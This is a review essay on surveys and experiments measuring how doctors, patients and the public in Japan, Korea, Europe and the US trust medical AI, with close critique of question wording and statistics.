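In a German patient survey cited by Tamori and colleagues, people with and without melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, were asked about using AI to diagnose it. Only 41% approved of AI as a stand-alone system, but 94% approved of it as support for a doctor. Doctors may differ from patients, but if the AI's role can shift approval by 53 percentage points, it could easily hide a real difference between two countries.

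The Japanese respondents may not have kept the definition in mind. Several questions imply that a doctor is present, such as whether physicians could easily operate the AI or quickly master it. A doctor answering these would naturally picture software that she uses herself. The question about willingness to use AI-driven medicine is also ambiguous, because the researchers worded it the same way for doctors and the public. Members of the public can only answer it as patients, but a doctor might answer as a patient or as a clinician. Suzuki and colleagues themselves describe the issue as willingness "to receive" care led by AI. The 3.54 is therefore weak evidence about whether Japanese doctors would depend on such an AI when treating others.

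Using the same wording in 2018 and 2025 makes the answers easier to compare, but the meaning of "AI" may have changed. Few people had talked to a language model in 2018, while by 2025 "AI" probably brought one to mind. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test statistically whether the questionnaire measured the same attitudes in both years. They also point out that doctors may have grown more comfortable with assistive software without becoming more willing to hand over diagnosis and treatment. A questionnaire with questions only about AI working without a doctor would not detect that change.

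### Knowledge, worry and acceptance

Suzuki and colleagues also used factor analysis to look for sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that a shared attitude lies behind each set. They found three sets. Sixteen questions formed a broad measure of acceptance, two measured how much respondents thought they knew about AI, and two measured concern about accountability and data leaks.

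People who rated their knowledge higher were somewhat more accepting of AI. The correlation was 0.32 in 2018 and 0.35 in 2025, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suzuki and colleagues call this moderate, but the two measures share only 10% to 12% of their variation (the correlation squared), so self-rated knowledge would help very little in predicting whether a respondent accepts AI.

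The link between knowledge of medical AI and willingness to use it may be weaker among doctors alone, because the analysis pools them with the public. Doctors claimed more knowledge than the public did and were more willing to use medical AI, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that greater familiarity with AI did not lead directly to greater willingness to use it. The results for the public fit this conclusion, since people's self-rated knowledge rose significantly but their willingness did not. These surveys can't be used to test it for doctors, because doctors' self-rated knowledge barely rose, from 2.66 to 2.73. Even in 2025, doctors rated their knowledge below the middle of the scale.

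Concern predicted acceptance even less well. Most respondents thought AI useful but fewer wanted to use it, and Tamori and colleagues had suggested that concerns about regulation and accountability were holding people back. If so, the most worried respondents should have been clearly less accepting, but the correlation between concern and acceptance was only weakly negative (−0.14 in 2018 and −0.22 in 2025). Respondents who wanted legislation tended to be slightly more accepting of AI than those who did not, perhaps because some of them expected to use AI and wanted to know the rules.

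None of these correlations is precise. The three-set model fits the data poorly by one standard measure in both years. In the 2018 data, the estimated link between the question about data leaks and the underlying "concern" has a strength of 1.395, but the maximum for such a model should be 1. Such a result usually means that the model is wrong or has too little data, and the concern measure rests on only two questions. Suzuki and colleagues treat the model as exploratory.

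### A survey by type of AI, and the views of trainees

In *Questionnaire Survey Investigating Trust in Medical AI*, the Japanese researchers Ema, Nagakura and Fujita (2020) argue that medical AI is too diverse to cover with a single question. They sorted it into types and then, in May and June 2019, surveyed 2,005 physicians about their concerns and their trust. That was five times as many doctors as Tamori and colleagues had reached six months earlier. The sorting matters because a doctor might reasonably want an explanation from an AI that proposes a treatment, but only a good record of accuracy from one that marks nodules on a scan.

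More recent Japanese work has instead measured attitudes to AI in general. For *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fujikawa, Mori and colleagues translated a questionnaire that German researchers had tried out on the general population, and tested it on medical trainees. In June and July 2025, 266 students and 60 residents (doctors in their first two years of training after medical school) filled it in. They came from five universities and nine hospitals and made up 9.2% of those eligible.

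The 326 trainees scored an average of 3.61 out of 5, where a higher score means a more positive attitude. Residents scored 3.70 and students in their first four years 3.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On individual questions, 88% of the trainees wanted to use technologies that rely on AI, and 90% looked forward to future developments. But 52% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", so at least 40% both wanted to use AI and feared it.

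Fujikawa and colleagues found that the 12 statements split into two sets, which they named anxiety and optimism. They concede that the split may only reflect wording, because one set contains all the negative statements and the other all the positive ones. The overlap between wanting and fearing AI comes directly from the counts, so it doesn't depend on that analysis. But none of the 12 statements mentions medicine. A student who is afraid of AI may be thinking of her job prospects or autonomous weapons, and have no concerns about software that reads X-rays.

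### Korean doctors before and after the tools arrived

The best-known Korean survey, *Physician Confidence in Artificial Intelligence* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected responses in May 2017, when Koreans were still discussing how the program AlphaGo had defeated a professional Go player. They sent the questionnaire to about 3,000 people, almost all of them graduates of one medical college or staff of its affiliated hospitals. The 669 who replied included 121 medical students.

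In a survey by Oh and colleagues, only 6% of doctors said they were familiar with AI, but 83% thought it useful in medicine. This is an early example of doctors welcoming something they knew little about, though a doctor can call a technology useful without being willing to depend on it. When asked about AI's main advantage, 62% chose its ability to supply large amounts of relevant data in real time, 19% chose speed, and only 10% chose a reduction in medical errors.

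In the 2017 survey, 294 of the 669 respondents (44%) agreed that AI's diagnostic ability is superior to a human doctor's clinical experience, but only 110 (16%) said they would follow the AI if it disagreed with them. So at least 184 people believed that AI diagnoses better than doctors but still would not follow it in a disagreement. Some may have thought that AI is better on average but that they would know when it was wrong. Others may have been thinking about who would be blamed.

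Students and doctors licensed for less than ten years rated AI's diagnostic ability higher than more senior doctors did. In the Japanese surveys, older doctors seem to have expected greater efficiency gains from AI than younger doctors did. Both results can be true, since the first is about whether AI is better than a doctor and the second is about whether it saves doctors time. Together they give reason to doubt that younger doctors are more favorable to AI in general.

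Since then, doctors in Korea have had real products to judge, with 149 AI-based medical software products approved by the end of 2022, three-quarters of them for radiology. In a 2021 survey of users of one tool that reads chest X-rays, trust levels were 66.5% among radiologists and 64.9% among other clinicians, according to *Korean radiologists report successful experience with chest x-ray AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The small gap suggests that trust in a familiar tool depended little on specializing in imaging. Participants used the software mainly to miss fewer diagnoses, and secondly because its results appeared conveniently in the hospital's image system. For 28% of them, looking at the AI's result had become a routine part of reading a chest X-ray.

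These users named a clinical benefit first, unlike the 2017 respondents, who rarely chose error reduction. Experience may have changed doctors' minds, but the questions also differed. The 2017 respondents were asked about AI in general, while these users were asked about a chest X-ray tool designed to catch findings that a tired reader might overlook. Preventing missed diagnoses is the obvious reason to use such a tool.

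Korean radiologists have AI tools but still want help with them. In the *2023 Survey on User Experience of Artificial Intelligence Software in Radiology*, which the Korean Society of Radiology published, most respondents wanted the society to provide education or guidelines on AI software.

InterMD, an online community for Korean doctors, polled 1,008 of its members about ChatGPT in 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Doctors Also Interested in 'ChatGPT'* reports that 38.3% had used it to get answers to medical questions, and that 71.8% described the answers as satisfactory. Members of an online community are probably quicker than other doctors to try a new website, so 38.3% is likely too high for the profession as a whole. Satisfaction is also weak evidence that the answers were correct, because a fluent wrong answer can satisfy a doctor who doesn't check it.

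### The Korean survey of October 2025

The Korea Health Industry Development Institute, a public agency that promotes the country's health industry, ran the largest recent survey. With the Korean Medical Association's help, it surveyed 2,125 doctors online between 16 and 21 October 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Half of Doctors Have Used Medical AI* reports that 47.7% of them had used medical AI.

Among these users, 83.3% had used AI to interpret images, 56.8% to analyse signals such as heart tracings, and 54.9% for help with text. By purpose, 68.0% had used it for diagnosis and 51.2% for screening. Given the share of doctors who were users, this means about a third of all those surveyed had used AI for diagnosis.

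82.3% named better workflow as a benefit of AI, 46.2% named better accuracy and 39.2% named more efficient use of staff. The newspaper report leaves unclear whether these are shares of the users or of everyone who answered. If they cover only users, more than half of the doctors with experience of AI did not name better accuracy as a benefit, but if they cover everyone, many of the answers are guesses by doctors who had never tried it.

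The gap between workflow and accuracy doesn't show that doctors distrust the AI's output. Respondents could evidently name several benefits, and a doctor who left out accuracy may still think the AI is accurate. For example, an AI that reads X-rays exactly as well as a radiologist would save her time without making her reports more accurate, so she could trust it completely and still tick workflow but not accuracy.

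Doctors who had not used AI most often cited a lack of information as a reason for not using it (54.4%), followed by lack of access (48.2%) and doubts about reliability (37.6%). Non-users who doubted its reliability made up about a fifth of the whole sample. As in the Italian survey, lack of access ranked above distrust. The most common concern among users and non-users alike was unclear legal responsibility after an accident.

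The agency wants doctors to adopt AI, and doctors with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to answer its survey. Still, the survey is a better source than industry surveys. *Innovativeness and trust in healthcare AI* (Whang, 2025) reports that 86% of Korean healthcare professionals in a survey for Philips expected AI to improve medicine. But Philips sells medical equipment that contains AI, and the "healthcare professionals" may not all have been doctors. Respondents could also expect AI to improve medicine while distrusting every product now on sale.

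### Comparing countries

The surveys differ in what they covered as well as in when and whom they asked.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | AI that the questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, Korea | May 2017 | 669 doctors and medical students | AI in medicine, no particular tool |
| Tamori and colleagues, Japan | Nov 2018 | 399 doctors, 600 public | AI that diagnoses and treats without a doctor |
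| Ema and colleagues, Japan | May – Jun 2019 | 2,005 doctors | Medical AI, sorted by type |
| Suzuki and colleagues, Japan | Jun 2025 | 300 doctors, 300 public | AI that diagnoses and treats without a doctor |
| Fujikawa and colleagues, Japan | Jun – Jul 2025 | 326 students and residents | AI of any kind, in or out of medicine |
| Korea Health Industry Development Institute | Oct 2025 | 2,125 doctors | Medical AI, such as software that interprets images |

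Korean and European figures on AI use are hard to compare because they measure different things. In Korea, 47.7% of doctors had used medical AI, including those who tried it once. The European figures describe current use: 48% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice in 2024, and 28% of British GPs used it in 2025. The similarity between the Korean doctors and European radiologists may therefore be a coincidence. Most of the Korean users had tried software that reads scans, which British GPs have little reason to use.

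Fujikawa and colleagues suggest that Japanese people tend to avoid uncertainty and so take up new technology gradually. Japanese trainees' average agreement with "I am afraid of AI" works out at 3.30, while German doctors averaged 1.97 for feeling anxious. This difference is weaker support for the cultural explanation than it appears, because the Germans were thinking about AI in medicine and the Japanese about AI of every kind. The Japanese respondents were also mostly students, and they answered after ChatGPT's release, while the Germans answered before it.

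The Korean and German researchers asked one closely matching question, whether AI is superior to a physician's clinical experience. In Korea, 44% agreed and 25% disagreed, while the Germans tended to disagree, with an average of 2.47. The two samples probably differed on this point, but the cause is unclear because the Koreans answered about four years earlier, soon after AlphaGo's victory, and nearly a fifth of them were still students.

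Comparing the order of answers within each survey is safer than comparing scores between surveys, because everyone who took a given survey saw the same definition. In 2025, Japanese doctors expected efficiency (3.62) more than accurate diagnoses (3.12), and Korean doctors named workflow far more often than accuracy. In 2017, Korean doctors chose speed about twice as often as fewer errors. In Germany, 83% of doctors expected faster routine work and 75% expected safer diagnosis and treatment, a smaller gap in the same direction. Doctors in all three countries were more confident that AI would save time than that it would improve their decisions. But an AI that reads scans saves little time if doctors repeat all of its work, so the benefit depends on their willingness to leave some of its output unchecked.

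## Is medicine a domain in which AI is distrusted?

Doctors in Europe, Japan and Korea have doubts about diagnostic AI, but whether medicine is a field in which people distrust AI depends on what is being compared. The claim could be that people trust AI less in medicine than in other fields, that they trust it less than they trust a human doctor, or that doctors trust it less than patients and the public do. The evidence supports only the second, and most people still want AI involved, with the doctor having the final say.

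### Medicine compared with other fields

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that people consistently expected it to do the most good in healthcare. In an international survey by Gillespie and colleagues (2023), which the review draws on, respondents expected greater personal benefits from AI in healthcare than in other fields, mainly through better diagnosis and treatment. They expected much less from AI that helps employers hire and promote staff, especially in Western countries and Japan.

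Biały and colleagues also report that people tolerate AI's risks somewhat more in healthcare than in hiring or online content recommendation. Tolerating risk is closer to trust than expecting a benefit is. Privacy is a partial exception. Park and Jones-Jang (2023) found that Americans' worries about security and surveillance reduced their trust in AI, especially in healthcare.

A Japanese survey that preceded Ema's 2019 study of doctors' trust in medical AI seems to show the opposite of the general pattern. In *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) asked AI researchers, social scientists, policy makers, science fiction writers and the public how much they would leave to intelligent machines. Respondents were fairly positive about AI in driving, disaster prevention and military activities, where society has to agree on what machines may do. In personal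 matters, such as life events and looking after their health, they tended to want humans to take the lead and use AI as a tool.

However, the health activities on the questionnaire were dieting, exercise, sleep, smoking and drinking. People who don't want AI to decide how much they drink may still be glad to have it check their X-rays. Tamori and colleagues nevertheless cite the results as evidence about AI in health care. They also cite a poll by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications about a use closer to diagnosis. In that poll, 81.5% of the experts would welcome AI that analyses data such as medical history and genes to detect disease.

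Low ratings for medical AI in Japan may also reflect views of AI in general. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes Japanese opinion as strikingly pessimistic in surveys that the research firm Ipsos ran in 32 countries. A low Japanese score for medical AI would therefore be weak evidence of distrust specific to medicine without a score for another field to compare it with.

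None of these comparisons reports results for doctors separately. The closest is a 2024 study of Italian civil servants by Giraldi, Rossi and Rudawska, in which healthcare employees were among those most willing to adopt AI, but these employees may not have been doctors. The claim that people trust AI less in medicine than elsewhere therefore looks wrong for the public. It remains untested for doctors, and those who hesitate to use medical AI might be just as reluctant to use AI outside medicine.

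### AI compared with a human doctor

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of patients. Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients, about half of them in radiology departments, filled in a questionnaire at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. When asked how much they trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, 43.6% answered "much" or "very much", 37.7% answered "medium", and only 18.6% answered "little" or "very little".

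The same mistake would exaggerate the difference between continents. In Europe 39.2% of patients trusted AI on their diagnosis, compared with 49.4% in Asia, but the shares with little or very little trust were almost the same (18% and 17%). The difference was mainly that more European patients chose the middle answer. The Asian figure is also weak evidence about Japan or Korea, since it combines patients from countries as different as China, India and Vietnam, and the questionnaire was not available in Korean.

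Busch and colleagues did not ask patients how much they trusted their doctors, so the 43.6% does not show that patients trusted AI less. Another question allows a better comparison, because patients imagined an AI about as accurate as doctors and chose who should make the diagnosis.

| Who should make the diagnosis | All patients | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
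| Both, with physicians deciding | 72.9% | 76.9% | 66.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% | 11.4% | 17.0% |
| Both, with AI deciding | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| AI alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 7.1% |

Almost four in five wanted a physician to have the final say, even though the question described the physician and the AI as equally accurate. But more than nine in ten wanted AI to take part. On another question, which didn't mention a doctor as an alternative, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. Only 6.9% wanted AI to decide when an equally accurate physician was available.

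Trust also varied with health. Half of the patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health. Busch and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care, but acknowledge that depression or bad experiences of healthcare could also explain the difference.

An American survey seems to contradict the finding that patients want AI involved. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 524 adults, who were asked which approach they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews.

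The wording of the questions is a better explanation than nationality for the gap between 62.8% and 6.6%. Nationality is probably not the cause, because only 5.2% of the North American patients in the hospital survey wanted physicians to work alone (though that group included Canadians and Mexicans). Busch and colleagues told patients to assume equal accuracy, whereas Kirchberger's respondents could assume that AI would do worse on a complex case. Kirchberger's respondents were also asked what they would trust most, which differs from what they would prefer, since someone may trust a good doctor's judgment most and still want a second check.

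The American sample is also weak. The respondents were volunteers from a commercial panel, 65% were men and only 4% were under 30. All 524 answered a question about how their doctor had reacted when they discussed information from AI, though probably not all of them had had such a conversation. The survey is better evidence that many Americans put a doctor's judgment first than that 63% of them want AI kept out. 94% said that a doctor's formal training in AI's limitations was essential or very important to their trust in the doctor's decisions, and such training would matter little to people who expected doctors not to use AI.

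In experiments, people also tend to favour humans over AI. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (2021) describes work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis from a human provider and 26% for one from an AI. Most preferred the human even when the human was more likely to misdiagnose them. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous* (2024), average trust was 5.76 for a human service preparing intravenous drugs and 4.79 for an AI service, a large difference (d = 0.93). This result shows that the preference extends beyond diagnosis to work in which patients have little contact with staff.

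The preference for humans is not universal. Biały and colleagues describe two American studies from 2020 with different results. Stai and colleagues surveyed 264 visitors to a state fair, who trusted AI and physicians about equally to make a diagnosis but trusted AI more to diagnose cancer. Juravle and colleagues found that participants trusted human doctors more, especially for high-risk diseases. Telling these participants that AI was better at diagnosis did not increase their trust in it, but giving them a choice while strongly nudging them towards the AI did. This suggests that they were partly resisting having AI imposed on them.

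People can also prefer a human while believing that AI has advantages. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023), respondents strongly preferred that human professionals make medical decisions, even though they thought these professionals were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions. Respondents split almost evenly on whether they would trust their own doctor to use AI for a diagnosis.

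Many patients' trust in AI depends on their trust in a doctor. The men interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) trusted AI partly because they had been treated well before and believed that professionals were accountable for it. A woman with breast cancer in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026) grew to trust a chatbot because it usually agreed with her physician, though she still trusted the physician more. Such patients would have little reason to trust an AI that their doctors did not trust.

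Doctors also seem to put human judgment first. In the 2017 Korean survey, far more respondents rated AI's diagnostic ability above a doctor's experience than said they would follow the AI in a disagreement. Biały and colleagues report that in a 2021 survey by Sassis and colleagues at a university in Cyprus, almost 60% of medical students and 48% of faculty agreed that the physician's opinion should prevail if an AI disagreed. These answers are about who should decide, which depends on responsibility as well as trust.

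### Doctors compared with patients and the public

The best direct evidence suggests that doctors are less suspicious of medical AI than the public, even though they know how diagnoses go wrong and may have to answer for the mistakes. Tamori and colleagues (2018) and Suzuki and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to Japanese doctors and members of the public, and the doctors were more willing to use AI-driven medicine. Some doctors may have answered as patients, since the wording allowed it. Even if they did, their medical knowledge had evidently not made them warier than other people of receiving such care.

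This fits the earlier Japanese survey of driving, disasters and daily life, in which the public chose "only humans" more often than the expert groups did. People who work with or study a technology may find it less strange. But the expert groups did not include doctors, and many had a professional interest in AI.

The European and Korean surveys of doctors had no matching samples of patients, so the two groups can only be compared indirectly there. Of the European hospital patients, 4.8% wanted AI to make the final decision or diagnose alone, and 5.8% of the German doctors saw AI as a sole decision maker. The questions differed, and the German doctors were unusually interested in AI, so the similar figures do not prove that doctors and patients agree, but they give no sign that doctors are more distrustful. In Japan, two convenience samples contradict the claim that doctors trust medical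 AI less than the public does, and the evidence from Europe and Korea does not support it.

### When is distrust misplaced?

People who distrust AI may be right to. Starke and Ienca's *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* classifies cases by whether a person trusts or distrusts an AI, whether the AI is trustworthy, and whether the person has good reasons for their attitude. Trust or distrust is well placed in only two of the eight possible combinations. Most of the examples in the table are theirs.

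| Attitude | The AI is | Reason for the attitude | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trustworthy | It has a good record and has passed proper tests | Well placed |
| Trust | Trustworthy | It is convenient to use | Misplaced |
| Trust | Untrustworthy | One recommendation matched the guidelines | Misplaced |
| Trust | Untrustworthy | The developer marketed it aggressively | Misplaced |
| Distrust | Trustworthy | It once gave dangerous, atypical advice | Misplaced |
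| Distrust | Trustworthy | The user believes an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's head | Misplaced |
| Distrust | Untrustworthy | Its training data left out the patient's ethnic group | Well placed |
| Distrust | Untrustworthy | The user imagines that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal | Misplaced |

Starke and Ienca argue that trusting a good AI because it is convenient is open to criticism even when the patient gets good advice. The habit matters more than the single case, because a person who trusts whatever is convenient will sooner or later trust a bad system in the same way. Similar reasoning applies when a good AI has once given dangerous advice. The user is right to reject that advice, but wrong to conclude that the AI's other advice is worthless.

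Starke and Ienca also treat distrust as more than a lack of trust. To distrust an AI is to judge it untrustworthy for a particular task. By this definition, the patients who answered "medium" did not distrust AI, and neither did the Italian and Korean doctors who had not used it because their workplaces did not have it.

Some of the doctors' doubts seem justified. Two-thirds of the British doctors in Warrington and Holm's survey worried about bias against some groups of patients, and half of the radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich wanted to know whose data a tool had been trained on. If the data included no patients like theirs, they have good reason to distrust the tool's output for those patients.

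Doubts about opacity are harder to judge. Three-quarters of the German doctors were concerned that they could not see how an AI reaches its decisions. Starke and Ienca distinguish internal trustworthiness, which comes from reasoning people can follow, from external trustworthiness, which comes from how a system performs in rigorous tests and under proper regulation. A doctor has good reason to be wary of an opaque tool that nobody has tested on patients like hers. If independent trials show that it works on such patients, opacity alone is a weak reason to distrust it, although she may still want help spotting its errors.

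Most of the interviewed radiologists preferred universities and hospitals to private developers, a preference that can also mislead them. A developer's motives and openness are relevant evidence when little else is known. But it would be a mistake to distrust a well-tested product only because a company made it, or to trust an untested tool because it came from a university.

Worry about legal liability does not fit any of the eight combinations. A doctor may think an AI is highly accurate and still not want to rely on it because she doesn't know who would be liable for an error. Better test results would do little to reassure her, and it would be wrong to count her caution as distrust of the AI.

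For most of the doctors surveyed, we can't tell whether their distrust was misplaced, because most questionnaires asked about AI in general rather than why a doctor distrusted a particular system for a particular task. Starke and Ienca note that people who wrongly distrust a good AI mostly harm themselves by giving up its help, but they are writing about patients. When a doctor makes the same mistake, her patient may go without a correct diagnosis.

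## Does a doctor's trust in AI depend on training or experience?

Doctors who have taken a course on AI, or who say they know it well, tend to view it more favourably than their colleagues. Years in practice show no such pattern. Senior doctors trusted AI slightly less than junior ones in a German experiment, but accepted it slightly more readily in a survey across Asia and the Pacific.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "experience", which can mean years in clinical practice, familiarity with AI, formal training in AI, or use of a particular tool. A surgeon with thirty years in practice may never have used a chatbot, while a first-year resident may use one every day without having been taught what errors it makes. Both may be unfamiliar with the X-ray software their hospital recently installed.

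### Clinical seniority

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists in Germany, who had 15 years of experience on average. For each of 24 sets of skin images, the dermatologists rated the lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers described the AI as about 80% accurate and made it misclassify five of the 24 lesions. Afterwards, the dermatologists answered questions about how much they trusted the AI.

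Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI less and moved less towards its advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its rating completely, the lower trust that came with each extra year reduced this movement by only about 0.001, or about 0.03 over thirty years.

Seniority also made no significant difference to how much the AI helped. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among the 62 dermatologists with up to five years' experience, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among the 161 with more. Both groups gained little because they rarely took the AI's advice. Their relative AI reliance (how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) was 10%, while their relative self-reliance (how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice) was 86%. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both good and bad, so senior dermatologists'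 lower trust led them to miss a few corrections but also avoid a few errors.

Senior gastroenterologists were somewhat keener on AI than junior ones. Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, surveyed 319 specialists in ten countries and territories, including Japan and South Korea. The questionnaire described AI for finding polyps in the bowel, judging their type and helping to remove them. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether they would accept each use and try it themselves, and whether they expected major risks. Doctors with less than five years in the specialty expected the most risk (4.58 on average) and those with more than twenty years the least (3.51). The table shows how acceptance varied with seniority and expected risk.

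| Time in the specialty | Acceptance among doctors who expected low risk | Acceptance among doctors who expected high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 5.01 | 5.32 |
| More than 10 years | 5.53 | 5.26 |

As expected, senior doctors accepted AI more readily if they thought it was safe. Surprisingly, junior doctors were more accepting if they expected more risk. This may be because the analysis adjusted for doctors' general attitude to AI. A junior doctor who expects major risks and still feels as positive about AI as her colleagues must see large benefits in it, and those benefits may make her willing to try it.

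The largest gap in the table is about half a point on a seven-point scale, so seniority was at most modestly linked to acceptance. Accepting AI in a described scenario is also different from trusting a tool after working with it, as the German dermatologists had. Acceptance also depends on the task. *Risk Perception, Acceptance, and Trust of Using AI in Gastroenterology Practice*, an earlier survey by the same team, found that doctors were much more open to AI that finds polyps than to AI that helps remove them.

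Other studies found little or no link with seniority. Heinrichs and colleagues surveyed 498 German doctors and found that neither age nor years of clinical experience had a notable association with enthusiasm or scepticism. With a sample this large, any link is probably small, at least among doctors who are interested in AI. Chief physicians were a little less sceptical than residents, however. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, a survey of doctors with intensive care experience, also found that age made a negligible difference.

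*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a small American study of AI advice on treatment, is much weaker evidence. It reports that clinicians' behaviour did not appear to vary with seniority. Five of the seven clinicians who ignored the AI were attending physicians (fully qualified specialists), as were both of those who trusted it. Nine people are far too few to show that seniority makes no difference.

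Doctors' views of AI can also vary with age but not with years in practice. In *Attitudes and perceptions of Chinese oncologists towards artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 89% of the youngest respondents trusted AI, compared with about half of all respondents. Younger doctors were also more likely to think AI beneficial, but years of practice made no significant difference to whether they thought so. In the 2017 Korean survey, junior doctors also rated AI's diagnostic ability higher than senior doctors did. Age may therefore affect doctors' views of AI in some places for reasons unrelated to clinical skill.

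Seniority is more clearly linked to how well a doctor resists wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

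*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar difference among 20 radiology residents. Those further along in their residency had much lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), but with so few residents, the exact size of the difference is very uncertain.

### Familiarity with AI and use of a particular tool

Familiarity with AI had the strongest link with enthusiasm in the German survey. When all 498 respondents were ranked from least to most enthusiastic, those who called themselves very familiar with AI in medicine ranked about 324th on average, and those not at all familiar about 170th. Heinrichs and colleagues report an effect size of r = 0.54, the largest in their study, but it compares only these two groups, of 39 and 35 doctors, and leaves out the other 85% of the sample. It therefore isn't comparable with the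 correlations in the Japanese surveys, which covered everyone who answered.

Another result from the German survey suggests that enthusiasm for AI often comes before use. Doctors who used AI at work had an average rank of 254, where a higher rank means more enthusiasm, compared with 196 for those who had no plans to use it. Doctors who planned to use AI at work but had not yet done so ranked highest, at 304, and their enthusiasm cannot have come from using it there. In the German intensive care survey, the 23% who had used AI in healthcare had a clearly more positive attitude than the rest, but some of them may have tried AI because they already liked the idea.

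Familiarity with technology in general may not affect trust in AI. Küper and colleagues asked the dermatologists how much they enjoyed exploring technical systems and how confident they were in handling them. Neither answer was significantly linked to trust in the AI. A general tendency to trust technology did predict trust in the AI, but a doctor can have that tendency without knowing much about technology. *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, cites a survey from Bahrain in which doctors' motivation had no link with their age or their knowledge of AI.

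*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), an American study, separates trust in AI from other favourable opinions of it. The researchers gave 420 family doctors and internists a scenario with a fictional decision aid called MedAssist. Some had to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and others whether to refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. The researchers randomly varied the type of decision, MedAssist's recommendation and the amount of information about the tool, but they could not randomise doctors' past exposure to AI. They counted a doctor as exposed if she had used AI in research or practice, or rated herself as quite or extremely familiar with it, so the measure mixes use with familiarity.

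Exposed doctors agreed more strongly that MedAssist had increased their confidence in their decision (by 0.27 points on a five-point scale) and had improved the care they could give (by 0.35 points). The abstract and the main text give different adjusted p-values for these results, but all are below 0.05. Exposure was not significantly linked to trust in MedAssist, comfort with it or willingness to use it.

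This null result is more informative than the one from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, because a sample of 420 doctors is large enough to reveal a strong link, though not necessarily a weak one. The study could detect some differences in trust, since it found that doctors deciding on a prescription were 0.21 points less inclined to trust MedAssist to give consistent recommendations than doctors deciding on a referral.

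Few researchers have isolated the effect of using an AI tool on doctors' trust in it. The Korean survey of chest X-ray software covered only people who used it, so it cannot show whether using it made them trust it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI, intended to give it credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The first ten gave the radiologists a reason for some trust but did not help them judge which later suggestions to doubt. Doctors in ordinary practice face a similar difficulty, because they can learn a tool's weak points only if they find out when it was wrong.

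### Formal AI training

The strongest evidence linking training with trust comes from France. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 756 professionals between December 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 440 were cardiologists and 184 allied health professionals, such as nurses and radiology technicians. The rest included managers, engineers and a few AI developers. Only 57 people, or 7.8% of those who answered the question, had received formal AI training.

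Bouali and colleagues defined high diagnostic trust as a score above 60 out of 100. Respondents with training had much higher odds of high trust than those without it (adjusted odds ratio 5.85, 95% confidence interval 2.04 to 24.69). Cardiologists also had higher odds than allied health professionals, but the odds ratio was only 1.59.

To see how large an odds ratio of 5.85 is, suppose that 40% of untrained professionals have high trust. Their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 5.85 gives odds of 3.9, so about 80% of trained professionals would have high trust. The ends of the confidence interval give 58% and 94%, so training could be associated with a moderate or a very large difference in trust. The result also depends on the assumed 40%; if it were 60%, the same ratio would give about 90%.

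The interval is wide because few respondents had training, and probably only a handful of those scored below the cutoff for high trust. If two or three of them had answered differently, the estimate could have changed considerably. Bouali and colleagues advise caution about the wide intervals in their results on training.

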